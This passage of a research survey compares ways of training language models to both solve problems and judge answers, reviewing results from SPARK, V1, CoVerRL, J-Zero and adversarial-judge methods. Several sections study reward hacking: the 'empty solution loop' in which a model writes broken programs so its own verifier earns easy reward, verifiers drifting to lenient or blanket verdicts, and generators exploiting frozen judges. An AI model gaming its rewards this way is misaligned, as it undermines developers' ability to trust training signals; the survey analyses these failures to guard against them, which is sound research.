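Alternating between solving and judging was the best combination at every model size, and mixing the two tasks within each step was the worst. Chen and colleagues attribute this to separating the two objectives but did not investigate why separation helps. At 3B, training on judging alone did as well as alternating, so the solving steps added nothing at that size.

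The averages don't show some large losses on individual benchmarks. Compared with training on solving alone, mixing lowered the 7B model's 2025 AIME score from 18.1% to 9.8% and its AMC23 score from 65.3% to 59.2%. Judging first lowered the same AIME score to 12.5%. Alternating lowered it by only 0.4 points and raised the scores on the other five benchmarks. At 3B, alternating lowered the AMC23 score by 3.2 points and the 2025 AIME score by 2.5, but raised the MATH500 score by 4.9. At 1.5B, it raised the scores on every benchmark.

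Meituan, a Chinese technology company, has used a similar schedule on a far larger model. According to the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), the company's 560-billion-parameter model switched to judging its own attempts when its progress at generating them stalled. Training put more weight on hard cases and tied the influence of judging to the quality of the attempts, to discourage shortcuts. The developers say this sped up training and improved the model's answers, but they publish no comparison with a run without it. They also say that even advanced reasoning models often struggle to tell whether their own attempts are correct, which is some evidence that scale alone does not solve the problem.

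### Preference labels instead of known answers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with images in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, testing transfer on less mathematical tasks and measuring how each training schedule affected judging. They trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on 40,000 pairs of answers to questions about images. People or GPT models had marked the better answer in each pair. The model reasoned about the two answers and then chose one. Nine-tenths of the reward was for choosing the marked answer, and the rest was for using the required format.

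For answering, the researchers used a version of the same model that had been trained on 70,000 questions about mathematics, charts and natural images. The table gives average scores on two judging benchmarks and 22 answering benchmarks.

| Training | Judging | Answering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 53.4 |
| Judging only | 68.1 | 56.4 |
| Answering only | 57.2 | 56.7 |
| Both mixed together | 64.9 | 55.5 |
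| Judging first, then answering | 62.9 | 56.5 |
| Answering first, then judging | 64.9 | 57.5 |

Training on judging, this time with preference labels, again improved answering nearly as much as training on answering did. Training on answering made the model a worse judge. Three other models trained for visual reasoning from the same starting model also judged worse than it did, with averages of 59.8, 53.9 and 32.3. The last model scored so low that it probably failed to follow the judging format much of the time. These models are about the same size as the one in Chen and colleagues' experiment that became a better judge by training to solve problems, so size alone does not explain that gain.

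Mixing again produced the weakest answers of the three combinations. The best order was to train judging last, which Chen and colleagues did not try. When the model was trained on answering after judging, its judging score fell from 68.1 to 62.9, which is a reason for developers who want to keep a good judge not to train answering last. Wang and colleagues did not try alternating between the two skills.

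Some of the improvement in answering might come from learning to reason before replying, so the researchers also trained a copy with a reward for the format alone, a control that the mathematics experiment lacked. On image reasoning, the untrained model averaged 42.1, the format-only copy 43.9 and the judge-trained copy 45.8. Learning to use the format therefore explains about half of that gain, but none of the gain on general questions about images, where the format-only copy did worse than the untrained model. They think that comparing answers against an image taught the model to look at images more carefully.

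The trained judge also helped to select among the model's own answers. The model wrote 128 answers to each question, and a judge picked one through repeated comparisons. Averaged over five benchmarks, accuracy was 54.9% for a single answer, 58.3% for a majority vote, 59.4% when the untrained model judged the answers and 64.0% when the trained model judged its own. This benefit is larger than in the voting test on mathematics, which used a smaller model. At least one of the 128 answers was correct on 93.9% of questions, though some correct answers to multiple-choice questions would have been lucky guesses.

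### Does judge training make a model better in general?

Judge training could still damage skills that these benchmarks do not cover, but Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* that learning to judge improves a model in general. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Base, a model with no previous training in following instructions. They had GPT-4o compare pairs of answers where the better one was already known, and kept only the judgements that were correct with the answers in both orders. The model first learned to imitate about 20,000 examples. Then, on pairs where GPT-4o had been wrong or inconsistent, the model wrote its own judgements, and DPO trained it to prefer the correct ones.

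The result was a strong judge, with 92.7% on RewardBench, compared with 87.0% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of the same base model. On seven general benchmarks, the two were nearly level:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Judge-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.1 | 82.4 |
| CMMLU (knowledge, in Chinese) | 80.6 | 83.6 |
| C-Eval (knowledge, in Chinese) | 82.3 | 83.4 |
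| BBH (reasoning) | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.2 | 91.4 |
| AlignBench (chat in Chinese, out of 10) | 7.41 | 7.31 |
| MT-Bench (chat, out of 10) | 8.82 | 8.89 |
| Average, out of 100 | 83.1 | 83.4 |

This result suggests that judge training can leave general ability intact. It is weaker evidence that judge training improves general ability, although Yu and colleagues take it as confirmation of that. The judge-trained model's whole advantage comes from the two Chinese knowledge tests. Without them, it is slightly behind, at 83.4 against 83.8. Its training may have helped it on those tests, because the procedure for rewriting the judging instructions specified Chinese 60% of the time.

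The comparison also can't isolate the effect of judging. About a fifth of the training data was ordinary chat, which the researchers added to preserve the model's other skills, and the model may have learned to reason and explain, as well as to judge, from GPT-4o's written judgements. The researchers do not report how the base model scored before any training. They also applied the DPO stage directly to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which raised its RewardBench score from 87.0% to 91.8%, but they tested that model only on RewardBench. Running the general benchmarks before and after that stage would have been a better test, because it would have shown how judge training affected a model that could already answer well.

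The way a model learns to judge seems to matter. When Wang and colleagues trained their model to imitate judgements written by GPT, its judging average rose by about a point at most, and its average on general questions about images fell from 58.6 to between 56.0 and 57.1. Rewarding correct verdicts instead raised both averages. Imitation trains the model to reproduce another model's wording, whereas reinforcement learning lets it keep any reasoning that leads to the right verdict. The general chat data in Yu and colleagues' mix may have protected their model from a similar drop.

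### What depends on having checkable answers

Getting labels is the main obstacle to using Chen and colleagues' method on other tasks. Their program needed reference answers to mark the solutions, drop problems that were too hard, and balance correct and incorrect solutions. No such program exists for a request such as drafting a difficult letter, so the labels would have to come from people, a stronger model or the model itself. The image experiment suggests that transfer can still occur with preference labels, but those labels also came from outside the model.

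The generator in the mathematics experiment also never learned from the judge's verdicts. Even in the alternating runs, its reward for solving problems came from known answers, as in Wu and Raghunathan's experiment. The experiment therefore measures how well practice at one task improves performance on the other. It does not show that a trained judge would improve a loop that relies on its own verdicts, which developers need mainly when they lack reference answers.

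Yu and colleagues did use their trained judge to supply the reward on a more open-ended task, but the judge was frozen and separate from the model being trained. It chose the best and worst of 16 answers from another of their models, and DPO on those pairs raised that model's AlignBench score from 7.20 to 7.60. Pairs chosen by GPT-4o raised it to 7.40. GPT-4o also graded the results, so the trained judge's advantage did not come from a grader that shared its preferences.

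Judging may also work unusually well in mathematics. Lu and colleagues found that filtering solutions with a judge helped most on mathematical and logical problems. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, but checking a fact usually requires already knowing it. Judge training can teach a model to use its knowledge more carefully, but it helps less when the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

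Yu and colleagues' judge shows a similar difference on RewardBench. It scored 11.3 points higher than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on reasoning, 7.2 higher on difficult chat and 4.2 higher on safety. Both models scored 96.6% on ordinary chat, which left little room to improve. The researchers say the judge is still not consistently precise on open-ended questions.

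## Joint reinforcement learning of solving and verifying in one model

Several systems reward one model for both solving and judging in the same training run. Rewarding the judgements requires separate labels for whether each one was right. If a problem has a known answer, a program can supply the label. Otherwise, the label has to come from the model's own answers.

### SPARK: reusing each solution as a judging exercise

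Reinforcement learning on problems with known answers leaves behind many solutions that a program has already marked right or wrong. Most systems discard them after one update. Liu, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *SPARK*, turned them into exercises for the same model. After the usual GRPO reward for correct answers, the marked solutions return as three kinds of task:

- **Pointwise:** decide whether one answer is correct.
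- **Pairwise:** choose the better of two answers.
- **Reflection:** decide whether an answer is correct and, if it is wrong, write a better one.

Some exercises show only the final answer and others show the reasoning behind it. The exercises need no further labelling and always come from the current model.

The researchers trained the image model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 19,000 problems and the text-only Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. The table gives average scores on mathematics and judging benchmarks.

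| Training | Image model: solving | Image model: judging | Text model: solving | Text model: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 42.0 | 51.2 | 45.3 |
| Solving only | 55.2 | 50.0 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Judging only | 53.7 | 51.0 | 51.6 | 42.0 |
| Solving and judging | 56.5 | 52.7 | 53.2 | 46.0 |
| SPARK | 58.8 | 54.1 | 56.6 | 57.3 |

The text model is stronger evidence for explicit judge training. Solving practice slightly lowered its judging score, while SPARK raised it by 12 points. In the image model, solving practice alone produced 8.0 of SPARK's 12.1-point gain in judging. Most of the 8.0 points came from one set of mathematical comparisons, where the score rose from 35.5 to 62.1. On another such set, SPARK scored 39.2 and the solving-only model 40.4, even though all of SPARK's judging exercises were mathematical.

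The average scores make the gains in solving look more secure than they are. In the text model, about two-thirds of SPARK's lead over solving-only training comes from a difference of seven problems on two competition sets of 30 and 40 problems. In the image model, SPARK's score also appears to include a procedure in which the model checks and rewrites its answer until it approves the result. The same procedure raised the solving-only model's score from 55.2 to 56.6, which cuts SPARK's lead from 3.6 points to 2.2. It lowered the untrained model's score from 49.1 to 39.9, largely because that model misjudged its own answers.

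In Liu and colleagues' method, a program supplies the generator's reward throughout training, so practice at judging can improve solving only through the shared weights. They nevertheless describe a feedback loop in which better judging gives the generator a better training signal.

It is also hard to tell which part of the practice helped. SPARK differs from the "solving and judging" run, which the paper describes only briefly, because it uses fresh examples and reflection tasks. In a further test, the solving average was 56.9 when the judge read only final answers or only reasoning, compared with 58.8 for a mixture of the two. No run left out the pairwise or reflection tasks. At 32 billion parameters, SPARK raised solving from 57.2 to 65.0 and judging from 58.0 to 61.0, but that experiment had no solving-only run for comparison.

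According to the paper, SPARK uses about half as much computation as reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. Training only on solving these problems doesn't need a reward model either, so the relevant figure is how much computation the additional exercises add, which the paper doesn't measure.

### V1: comparing the model's own programs

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled the amount of practice more closely. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 24,000 programming problems and used tests to decide whether each program was correct. For each problem, the model wrote eight programs in the solving-only run, and four programs and four judgements in the joint run, so both runs produced the same number of texts.

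The verifier compares two programs because untrained models judged poorly when they scored programs one at a time. On one problem, a model gave 12 of 16 programs the maximum score. When GPT-OSS-20B chose among 16 of its own programs, comparing them in pairs raised its accuracy on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, from 66.1% to 73.3%. However, when comparing pairs, the judge sometimes preferred a more elaborate but incorrect program to a simple, correct one.

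The joint run maximises the sum of two objectives:

$$
J = J_{\text{solve}} + \lambda J_{\text{verify}}
$$

with λ set to 1. A program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. For the other objective, the verifier gives programs A and B scores *v* between 0 and 1, and its reward is

$$
r_{\text{verify}} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} \mathbb{1}\big[\,|v_i - y_i| \le 0.2\,\big]\,\big(1 - |v_i - y_i|\big)
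$$

where *y* is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. Scores of 0.9 for a correct program and 0.1 for an incorrect one earn 0.9. If the verifier gives the incorrect program 0.4 instead, that half of the reward disappears and it earns 0.45.

Singh and colleagues added the cut-off at 0.2 because the verifier otherwise learned to score everything near 0.5, which they call a safe bet. This explanation is incomplete. Without the cut-off, a score *v* for a program that is correct with probability *p* earns an average reward of *pv* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *v*). This is linear in *v*, so the best score is 0 or 1 unless *p* is exactly one half. A score near 0.5 is therefore safe without being the most rewarding, though it gives up little reward when the verifier can hardly tell correct programs from incorrect ones. The paper reports that the model's solving collapsed without the cut-off, but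 gives no figures.

The jointly trained model became the better solver with half as many attempts at each problem. Its first-attempt accuracy was 2.9 and 2.7 points higher than the solving-only model's on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and 8.7 points higher on CodeContests. Extending the solving-only run with fewer attempts per problem did not improve it. V1 got these results by training the model on both tasks in every step, the schedule that did worst in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*.

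Two changes to the judging task made the results worse:

- **Scoring one program at a time.** A verifier trained this way was less useful for choosing among 16 programs. On one version of LiveCodeBench, the chosen program was correct 47.4% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the pairwise version. First-attempt accuracy on CodeContests was also about 6 points lower.
- **Using old programs.** When the exercises came from programs that the starting model had written in advance, results were worse on all three benchmarks. Fresh answers had mattered in SELF-JUDGE as well, though there they trained the generator.

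The equal number of texts makes this a fairer test than the one in SPARK, although a judging prompt contains two programs, which take more computation to read. The results also come from only one model and 150 training steps. The joint model still did better when both models chose among 16 programs by the same tournament, but it also wrote better programs, so this result does not show that it judged better.

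### The empty solution loop

Rewarding one model for both roles creates a risk that does not arise when the generator and the verifier have separate weights and objectives. The generator can make the verifier's task trivial by answering badly. Singh and colleagues call this the empty solution loop:

1. The generator writes empty or obviously broken programs for a problem.
2. The system pairs two of them as a judging exercise.
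3. The verifier scores both near 0 and earns almost the full reward, with no need to understand the problem.
4. Judging reward stays high while the model gets worse at solving, and the next round brings more such pairs.

This state can be attractive because the sum of the two rewards can be higher than when the model solves some problems. Suppose a model solves 40% of its problems and earns an average judging reward of 0.5, for a total of 0.9. If it solved no problems and rejected every program, it would earn 0 for solving and 1 for judging, for a higher total of 1.0.

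When all four attempts at a problem fail, GRPO provides no training signal for solving, so the solving reward cannot discourage empty programs, even though they earn no reward directly. The judging reward still updates the shared weights, with no signal from the solving reward to move the model back towards solving.

The remedy is to train the verifier only on pairs that contain at least one correct program. If every program is empty, no such pairs exist, so the model earns no reward for either judging or solving, and the total in the example falls from 1.0 to 0.

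The pairing rule leaves some incentive to submit empty programs, because a correct program next to an empty one is still easy to judge. But an empty program can't earn a solving reward, which limits the advantage. The rule also means that the verifier never trains on two wrong programs, although it will often see such pairs on the hardest problems. This matters little when the verifier only has to rank candidates, but more when it has to decide whether any of them is good enough. The paper reports no run without the rule, so it doesn't show how quickly the loop develops or how much damage it does.

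### Majority votes in place of known answers

When the correct answers are unknown, training for both solving and verifying requires another source of labels. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used the model's most common answer as the label, as Shafayat and colleagues had done, and added a verifier to catch cases where that answer was wrong.

A wrong majority does less harm early in training, when the model's answers still vary. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and the model writes 32 solutions. Ten end in 15, two end in 12, and the other twenty are scattered over different wrong answers. The majority label, 15, is wrong, but the twenty scattered solutions still correctly get no reward, so only 12 of the 32 rewards are wrong. Training then makes the answers more alike. Once 28 solutions end in 15 and four in 12, every reward is wrong. Pan and colleagues call this the consensus trap.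 With plain majority voting, the share of correct rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base fell from about 95% to 80% during training.

In CoVerRL, the model writes 32 solutions to each problem, finds the majority answer and then verifies up to eight of the solutions that reached it. The problem stays in training only if the verifier approves more than half of them. Solutions earn a reward for matching the majority answer. The verifier earns a reward for approving majority solutions and for rejecting a solution with the least common answer, and it judges both kinds equally often. Whenever it rejects a solution, the model writes six corrected versions, which also earn a reward for matching the majority answer.

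The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Untrained | Majority voting | CoVerRL, first attempt | CoVerRL, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.4% | 33.1% | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.8% | 30.0% | 33.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7% | 41.1% | 43.8% | 45.8% |

A much simpler filter, which needs no verifier, achieves part of this gain. It drops problems on which the majority answer had less than about a fifth of the votes, and it raised the smallest model's first-attempt average to 35.2%. Its effect on the labels weakened as training made the answers more alike, because it cannot detect an error that most solutions share.

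The verifier improved less than its accuracy on its own solutions suggests. For Qwen2.5-7B, that accuracy rose from 54.0% to 86.5% on MATH500. But the share of problems the model solved on the first attempt also rose, from 50.1% to 76.8%, so the accuracy of a verifier that approved everything would have risen by almost 27 points. On a fixed set of mathematical comparisons from RewardBench, the same model's score rose from 49.7 to 60.9, and the other two models gained 9.6 and 11.4 points. This is better evidence that judging improved, because the solutions being judged did not change.

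### Frozen and updated verifiers

Pan and colleagues also tested the effect of removing parts of the method, including updates to the verifier. These are the averages over the same four benchmarks for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Version | First attempt | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Without corrected solutions in training | 35.0% | 34.2% |
| Without filtering by the verifier | 34.6% | 36.8% |
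| Without updating the verifier | 33.4% | 33.5% |
| Majority voting alone | 33.1% | 33.0% |

Freezing the verifier removed nearly all of the benefit, while removing the filter altogether did less harm. The usual explanation, that a frozen verifier lets more wrong labels through, is therefore incomplete, because it implies that removing the filter should do at least as much harm. Practice at judging and correcting seems to help the model even when its verdicts don't affect the labels. Freezing the verifier probably also reduced the correction practice, because the model writes corrections only after a rejection, and the untrained verifier missed most wrong answers.

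Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, made a similar comparison with Qwen3-4B-Base. Their method trains on unlabelled problems and uses the verifier differently depending on how many solutions share the majority answer:

- **At least 60%:** the majority answer becomes the label and trains both roles.
- **Between 40% and 60%:** the majority answer trains only the generator.
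- **Below 40%:** the verifier checks up to five candidate answers eight times each. The most common candidate that it approves more than half the time becomes the label for both roles. If it approves none, the system skips the problem.

The researchers chose these ranges because the verifier improved on majority voting by more than 5 points when the votes were widely spread, but had almost no advantage in the middle range or above.

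The verifier's error rate rose above 0.35 during training when it was frozen, but fell to a negligible level when it was updated jointly with the solver. Freezing the verifier also lowered results on all five benchmarks in the comparison. On the 2025 AIME, it lowered average accuracy from 18.2% to 9.8% and the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was correct from 47.0% to 28.8%.

Li and colleagues say the error rate rose because the generator kept changing while the verifier stayed at the level of the untrained model. This fits the earlier cases in which generators outgrew or exploited frozen judges. But the updated verifier also learned to give its verdicts in the required format, and the paper does not make clear whether errors were counted against the true answers or the model's own labels. In the latter case, a falling error rate would partly mean that the verifier had learned to agree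 with the majority.

The AIME result is large, but the set has only 30 problems, and other tests suggest a smaller role for the verifier. The method also gives a bonus to correct-looking solutions of unusual length, to keep the model's approaches varied. Removing this bonus lowered average first-attempt accuracy on five benchmarks from 42.3% to 37.0%. Removing the verifier as well lowered it only to 35.8%. The paper describes that further drop as consistent across benchmarks, but accuracy rose on two of the five. The bonus and the verifier may depend on each other, since a verifier has little to choose between if all the solutions are alike.

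Neither paper explains exactly what "frozen" meant in a model whose two roles share weights. A separate copy of the starting weights may have done the judging, as in SELF-JUDGE. Or the current model may have kept judging without any reward for its verdicts, which would make it an emergent judge. The description of a static verifier in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* fits a separate copy better. If the judge was a separate copy, the experiment compares an explicitly trained judge with an unchanged one and leaves out the emergent case.

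### When the majority is wrong

If the majority label is wrong, both roles can learn the same mistake. In the example above, the generator earns a reward for answering 15, and the verifier earns one for approving solutions that end in 15. The verifier may also earn a reward for rejecting a solution that ends in 12, the correct answer, if that answer is the rarest. After the update, the model writes 15 more often and approves it more readily, so the filter is less likely to catch the error the next time the problem appears.

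CoVerRL's filter breaks this cycle only if the verifier already rejects the majority answer. Rejection removes the problem from the training set, so the verifier gets no reward for it even when it is correct, whereas approving the majority answer is rewarded. The verifier's ability to catch confident errors must therefore carry over from training on rejecting rare ones.

Some ability carried over. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share of wrong majority labels that the verifier caught rose from 22% to nearly 50%, while it discarded only about 5% of the correct ones. The share caught should have fallen if the two roles had mainly been reinforcing each other's mistakes. Still, about half of the wrong labels got through. If 70% of majority labels were correct to begin with, about 82% of those left after filtering would be correct. Across the three models, 5% to 13% of the verifier's own rewards were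 wrong.

The method of Li and colleagues is more exposed to confident errors, because it trains both roles without a check whenever at least 60% of solutions agree. By the end of training, about 70% of its labels were right. About 80% of its rewards were correct, while the share for plain majority voting fell to about 40%. Solving-only training on the true answers still gave better first-attempt results, by 3.1 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 6.2 for the 8-billion one. Wrong labels probably account for some of this gap, but the paper does not include a run with the same two-role training and true labels, which would show how much of the gap they explain.

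Joint training can also fail when the verifier learns to reject almost everything, regardless of the answer. This happened when Pan and colleagues combined majority labels with an existing method that did not balance the verifier's examples. Accuracy after correction fell from about 45% to nearly zero, and first-attempt accuracy then collapsed too. The two methods also used different training algorithms, so the lack of balance may not be the only cause.

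In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) observed the opposite failure in a model that checked its own answers against a list of requirements. When both roles were trained only on the verifier's own reward, the verifier became more lenient. Measured reward rose, but accuracy on IFEval, a test of instruction-following scored by a program, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. They stabilised training with correctly labelled judging examples and a penalty for approving too much. This danger comes from the shared weights, since a fixed verifier cannot become more lenient.

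### Separating better labels from more practice

In both label-free systems, updating the verifier worked better than freezing it, but an update changes several things at once. The labels may become more accurate, the model gets more practice at reasoning about solutions, and the verifier learns the format of its task. For CoVerRL's smallest model, about a fifth of the training samples came from verification and nearly half from corrections. CoVerRL used up to 20% more samples in total than the majority-voting run. V1 kept the number of texts equal, but all its rewards came from known answers, so its verifier had no effect on the labels.

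A cleaner experiment would give the model the same judging practice in two runs and change only the verifier that filters the labels. One run would use the current verifier and the other a frozen copy from the start of training, so any difference between them would come from the labels. A third run, in which the current model filters the labels but receives no reward for its verdicts, would test emergent judging.

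Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, made part of this comparison in a model that generates images and scores how well they match a prompt. The judge was a frozen copy in one version, while in the other it shared the generator's changing weights but received no training of its own. The generator learned to exploit both judges, and the shared judge did worse. Its ability to separate good images from bad ones on a fixed test fell from 0.812 to 0.630, where 0.5 is chance. The frozen judge's score on this test could not change, but its agreement with outside scoring models on new images fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator changed.

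Chen and Pan then tried updating the frozen judge between rounds, using its own labels. Agreement recovered briefly after each update, but the peaks shrank from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds. They eventually added outside scores, and scoring one image in sixteen this way was enough to beat a system that scored every image externally. CoVerRL also used labels from the model, but took them from a vote over many solutions instead of from the verifier's verdicts. The vote gave the verifier information that a single judgement did not contain, which may be why updating the verifier kept helping throughout that experiment.

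## J-Zero and adversarial judges: labels taken from how an answer was made

A majority vote only works when answers can match exactly, as numbers can. Two good cover letters will almost never match, so on open-ended tasks a developer has neither an answer key nor a vote to train a judge with. The judge's own scores are always available, but training on them may only reinforce its biases. When Chen and Pan updated their image judge on its own labels, the benefit shrank with each round.

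Labels can also come from how each answer was made. If one procedure usually produces better answers than another, a developer can label the first procedure's answers as better without anyone reading them. J-Zero, built by Chu and colleagues, trains its judge on such labels. Reinforced Adversarial Learning labels answers even more simply, by whether they came from a collection of good examples or from the generator.

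### Three roles and two kinds of pair

J-Zero starts without any tasks or answers. A task-writer, which the paper calls the Challenger, writes requests, a solver answers them, and a judge scores each answer between 0 and 1. The task-writer and the solver start as copies of one model, Qwen3-4B-Base in most of the experiments, and then train separately. The judge is Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that other developers had already trained on preference data.

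Each round has three stages:

1. The task-writer trains for 5 steps. Its reward for a task is one minus the average score of the solver's answers, less a penalty for tasks that resemble others in the batch. Hard tasks therefore earn more.
2. The solver trains for 15 steps to earn high scores, using the tasks on which the scores of its answers vary most.
3. The judge trains for 8 steps on pairs of answers to tasks held back for this purpose.

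Half of the judge's pairs rank the solver's answer above the task-writer's answer to the same task, because the solver has practised answering such tasks and the task-writer has only practised setting them. For the other half, the task-writer splits a task into three to five subtasks, the solver answers each one, and the task-writer combines the results. The combined answer is labelled as better than the solver's single-attempt answer. These pairs are meant to expose the judge to better answers than the solver can currently write alone, so that it can recognise such answers when the solver starts to produce them.

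The judge is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss that RLHF uses for reward models, −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are the judge's raw scores for the winning and losing answers. The only change is that the choice of winner comes from how the answers were made instead of from a human rater.

Chu and colleagues wanted labels that do not depend on the judge, but the first kind of pair still depends on it indirectly, because the solver has just been trained to get high scores from this judge. If the judge overrates long answers, the solver will write longer answers than the task-writer does, and the pairs will train the judge to prefer longer answers. The second kind of pair may offset some of this, because the solver's ordinary answer is the loser in those pairs.

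### How often the labels were right

To check the labels, Chu and colleagues showed the pairs to Claude Opus 4.8 in both orders and left out ties. In the first round, Claude chose the solver's answer over the task-writer's in 87.9% of pairs. That share later fell to about 66%, which the researchers attribute to harder tasks that neither role could answer well.

The combined answers started far worse. Claude preferred them to the single-attempt answers in only 21.1% of pairs in the first round and in fewer than half until the fourth. The figure later reached 70% to 80%. Chu and colleagues explain that splitting a task helps only if the solver can do the parts. The task-writer may also have joined the parts badly. Claude had instructions to penalise answers that contained leftovers such as subtask headings, which a small model could easily have failed to remove.

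The judge trained on equal numbers of both kinds, so only about 55% of its labels in the first round were right. The wrong labels all favoured combined answers. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but these can train the judge to favour whatever distinguishes combined answers, including their faults. The solver would then learn to imitate those faults.

This does not seem to have happened. The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, rose steadily over the rounds. A judge trained only on the combined-answer pairs also produced a better solver than a frozen judge did, even though those were the pairs with the bad early labels. This is probably because the judge already scored 92.61% on RM-Bench before the loop, and eight small updates per round could not undo much of that. A judge that starts near chance, like the prompted Mistral-7B in Zhou and colleagues' experiment,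 would lack this protection. The simplest precaution would be to leave out the combined answers until an outside check shows that they are usually better.

### The ceiling set by a frozen judge

Once the solver's answers are too good for a frozen judge to tell apart, the judge provides little signal for further training. Chu and colleagues tested for this limit by running J-Zero with and without updates to the judge. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter solver's average scores on 11 benchmarks with checkable answers and 3 open-ended ones.

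| Judge | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the loop) | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| 8B, frozen | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| 8B, updated on solver-over-task-writer pairs only | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| 8B, updated on combined-over-single-attempt pairs only | 53.68 | 19.55 |
| 8B, updated on both | 54.38 | 20.81 |
| 3B, frozen | 52.06 | 19.58 |
| 3B, updated on both | 52.62 | 22.33 |

With the 8B judge, the frozen and updated runs stayed close for three rounds, and then the frozen run levelled off. The frozen judge still produced more than four-fifths of the total gain on checkable tasks and three-fifths on open-ended ones, so updating the judge mattered more for the open-ended tasks.

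Chu and colleagues interpret the plateau as the point where the solver reached the frozen judge's ceiling. But the runs separated at about the time the combined-answer labels first became mostly right, so part of the gap may have opened because judge training had started to work. The smaller judge's result fits a ceiling less well. When frozen, it produced a solver that scored 3.2 points higher on open-ended tasks than the larger frozen judge's solver, though a smaller judge should presumably have a lower ceiling. Updating the larger judge added 4.4 points, which is not much more, and with a single score for each setting, it is hard to tell how much of either difference is chance. The better evidence for updating is that it helped with both judges and on both kinds of task.

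The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 92.61% to 93.95%. The gain came from pairs in which the better answer is written more plainly than the worse one, where accuracy rose from 85.08% to 89.85%. Where the better answer is more elaborate, accuracy fell slightly, from 97.40% to 96.66%. The judge therefore became less biased toward polished answers, which suggests that training the solver to score well with the judge had little effect on the judge's own training.

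J-Zero kept improving through all ten rounds, while two earlier methods peaked in the second. One of them, *G-Zero* (2026), also takes labels from how answers were made, but instead of using a judge, it trains the generator directly to prefer answers written with the help of a hint over answers written without one. It raised the open-ended average by 1.3 points, compared with 11.2 for J-Zero. This shows that labels of this kind are not enough on their own, but the two systems differ in too many ways to tell what the judge contributed.

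Two-thirds of J-Zero's open-ended gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where the length-controlled win rate rose from 6.22% to 28.56%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained much less than the Qwen base models, with 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones. It had already been through instruction training, so some of the Qwen models' larger gains may come from teaching a base model to behave like an assistant.

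J-Zero is good evidence for updating a judge, but not for using one model as both judge and generator. Its judge has its own weights and never writes an answer, so training the judge could not interfere with answering. The judge had also already learned to judge from preference data outside the loop, and the experiment includes no emergent judge for comparison. Chu and colleagues leave a judge built from the same base model as the other roles to future work.

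*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, as task-writer, solver and judge, and reports an average improvement of 4.54%. But the judge earns a reward only for stating its score in the required format, not for scoring correctly, so its accuracy is still emergent.

### Telling reference answers from generated ones

In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) use Reinforced Adversarial Learning for tasks where good answers are easy to collect but hard to score. The judge receives a prompt and one answer, without the reasoning behind it. It replies A to label the answer as coming from the reference collection, or B to label it as the generator's. The correct reply is always known because it depends only on where the answer came from. The generator's reward is the probability the judge gives to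 A, and GRPO trains the generator to raise it.

If the judge sees equal numbers of both kinds of answer, the best reply it can give is

$$
D^*(x,y) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \pi(y \mid x)}
$$

where *p*_ref is how often the answer occurs among the references and π is how often the generator writes it. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove the corresponding result for a judge trained on pairs, whose ideal score is the logarithm of the ratio *p*_ref/π plus a constant for each prompt.

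Suppose 80% of the references open with a question and 20% with a statement, while the generator's answers do the reverse. The ideal judge gives answers that open with a question 0.8 and the others 0.2, so the generator learns to open with a question more often. Once it does so 80% of the time, both kinds of answer score 0.5 and the scores no longer favor either. A frozen judge would go on giving 0.8 and 0.2, and the generator would end up opening every answer with a question. This kind of judge therefore has to be updated as the generator changes.

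The formula also shows that an answer earns a high score for being typical of the references and unlike the generator's usual output, so an answer better than any reference can lose because it is unusual. If training succeeds completely, the judge can only guess which answers are references. Unlike the other loops with explicit judge training, this one is not meant to produce a better judge.

Bou and colleagues first tested the method on three tasks with known answers, and used those answers only to measure the results. The generator had to multiply four-digit numbers, solve Countdown puzzles by editing a short program, or work out a molecule's chemical formula from a text description of its structure. Countdown scores include partial credit.

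| Task and generator size | Rewarded with known answers | Adversarial judge of the generator's size | Larger adversarial judge | Fine-tuned on the references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 0.6B | 93.8% | 86.1% | 94.9% (4B) | 0.5% |
| Countdown, 1.7B | 85.8% | 71.8% | 87.8% (32B) | 44.9% |
| Chemical formulas, 8B | 67.9% | 77.3% | 81.6% (32B) | 94.5% |

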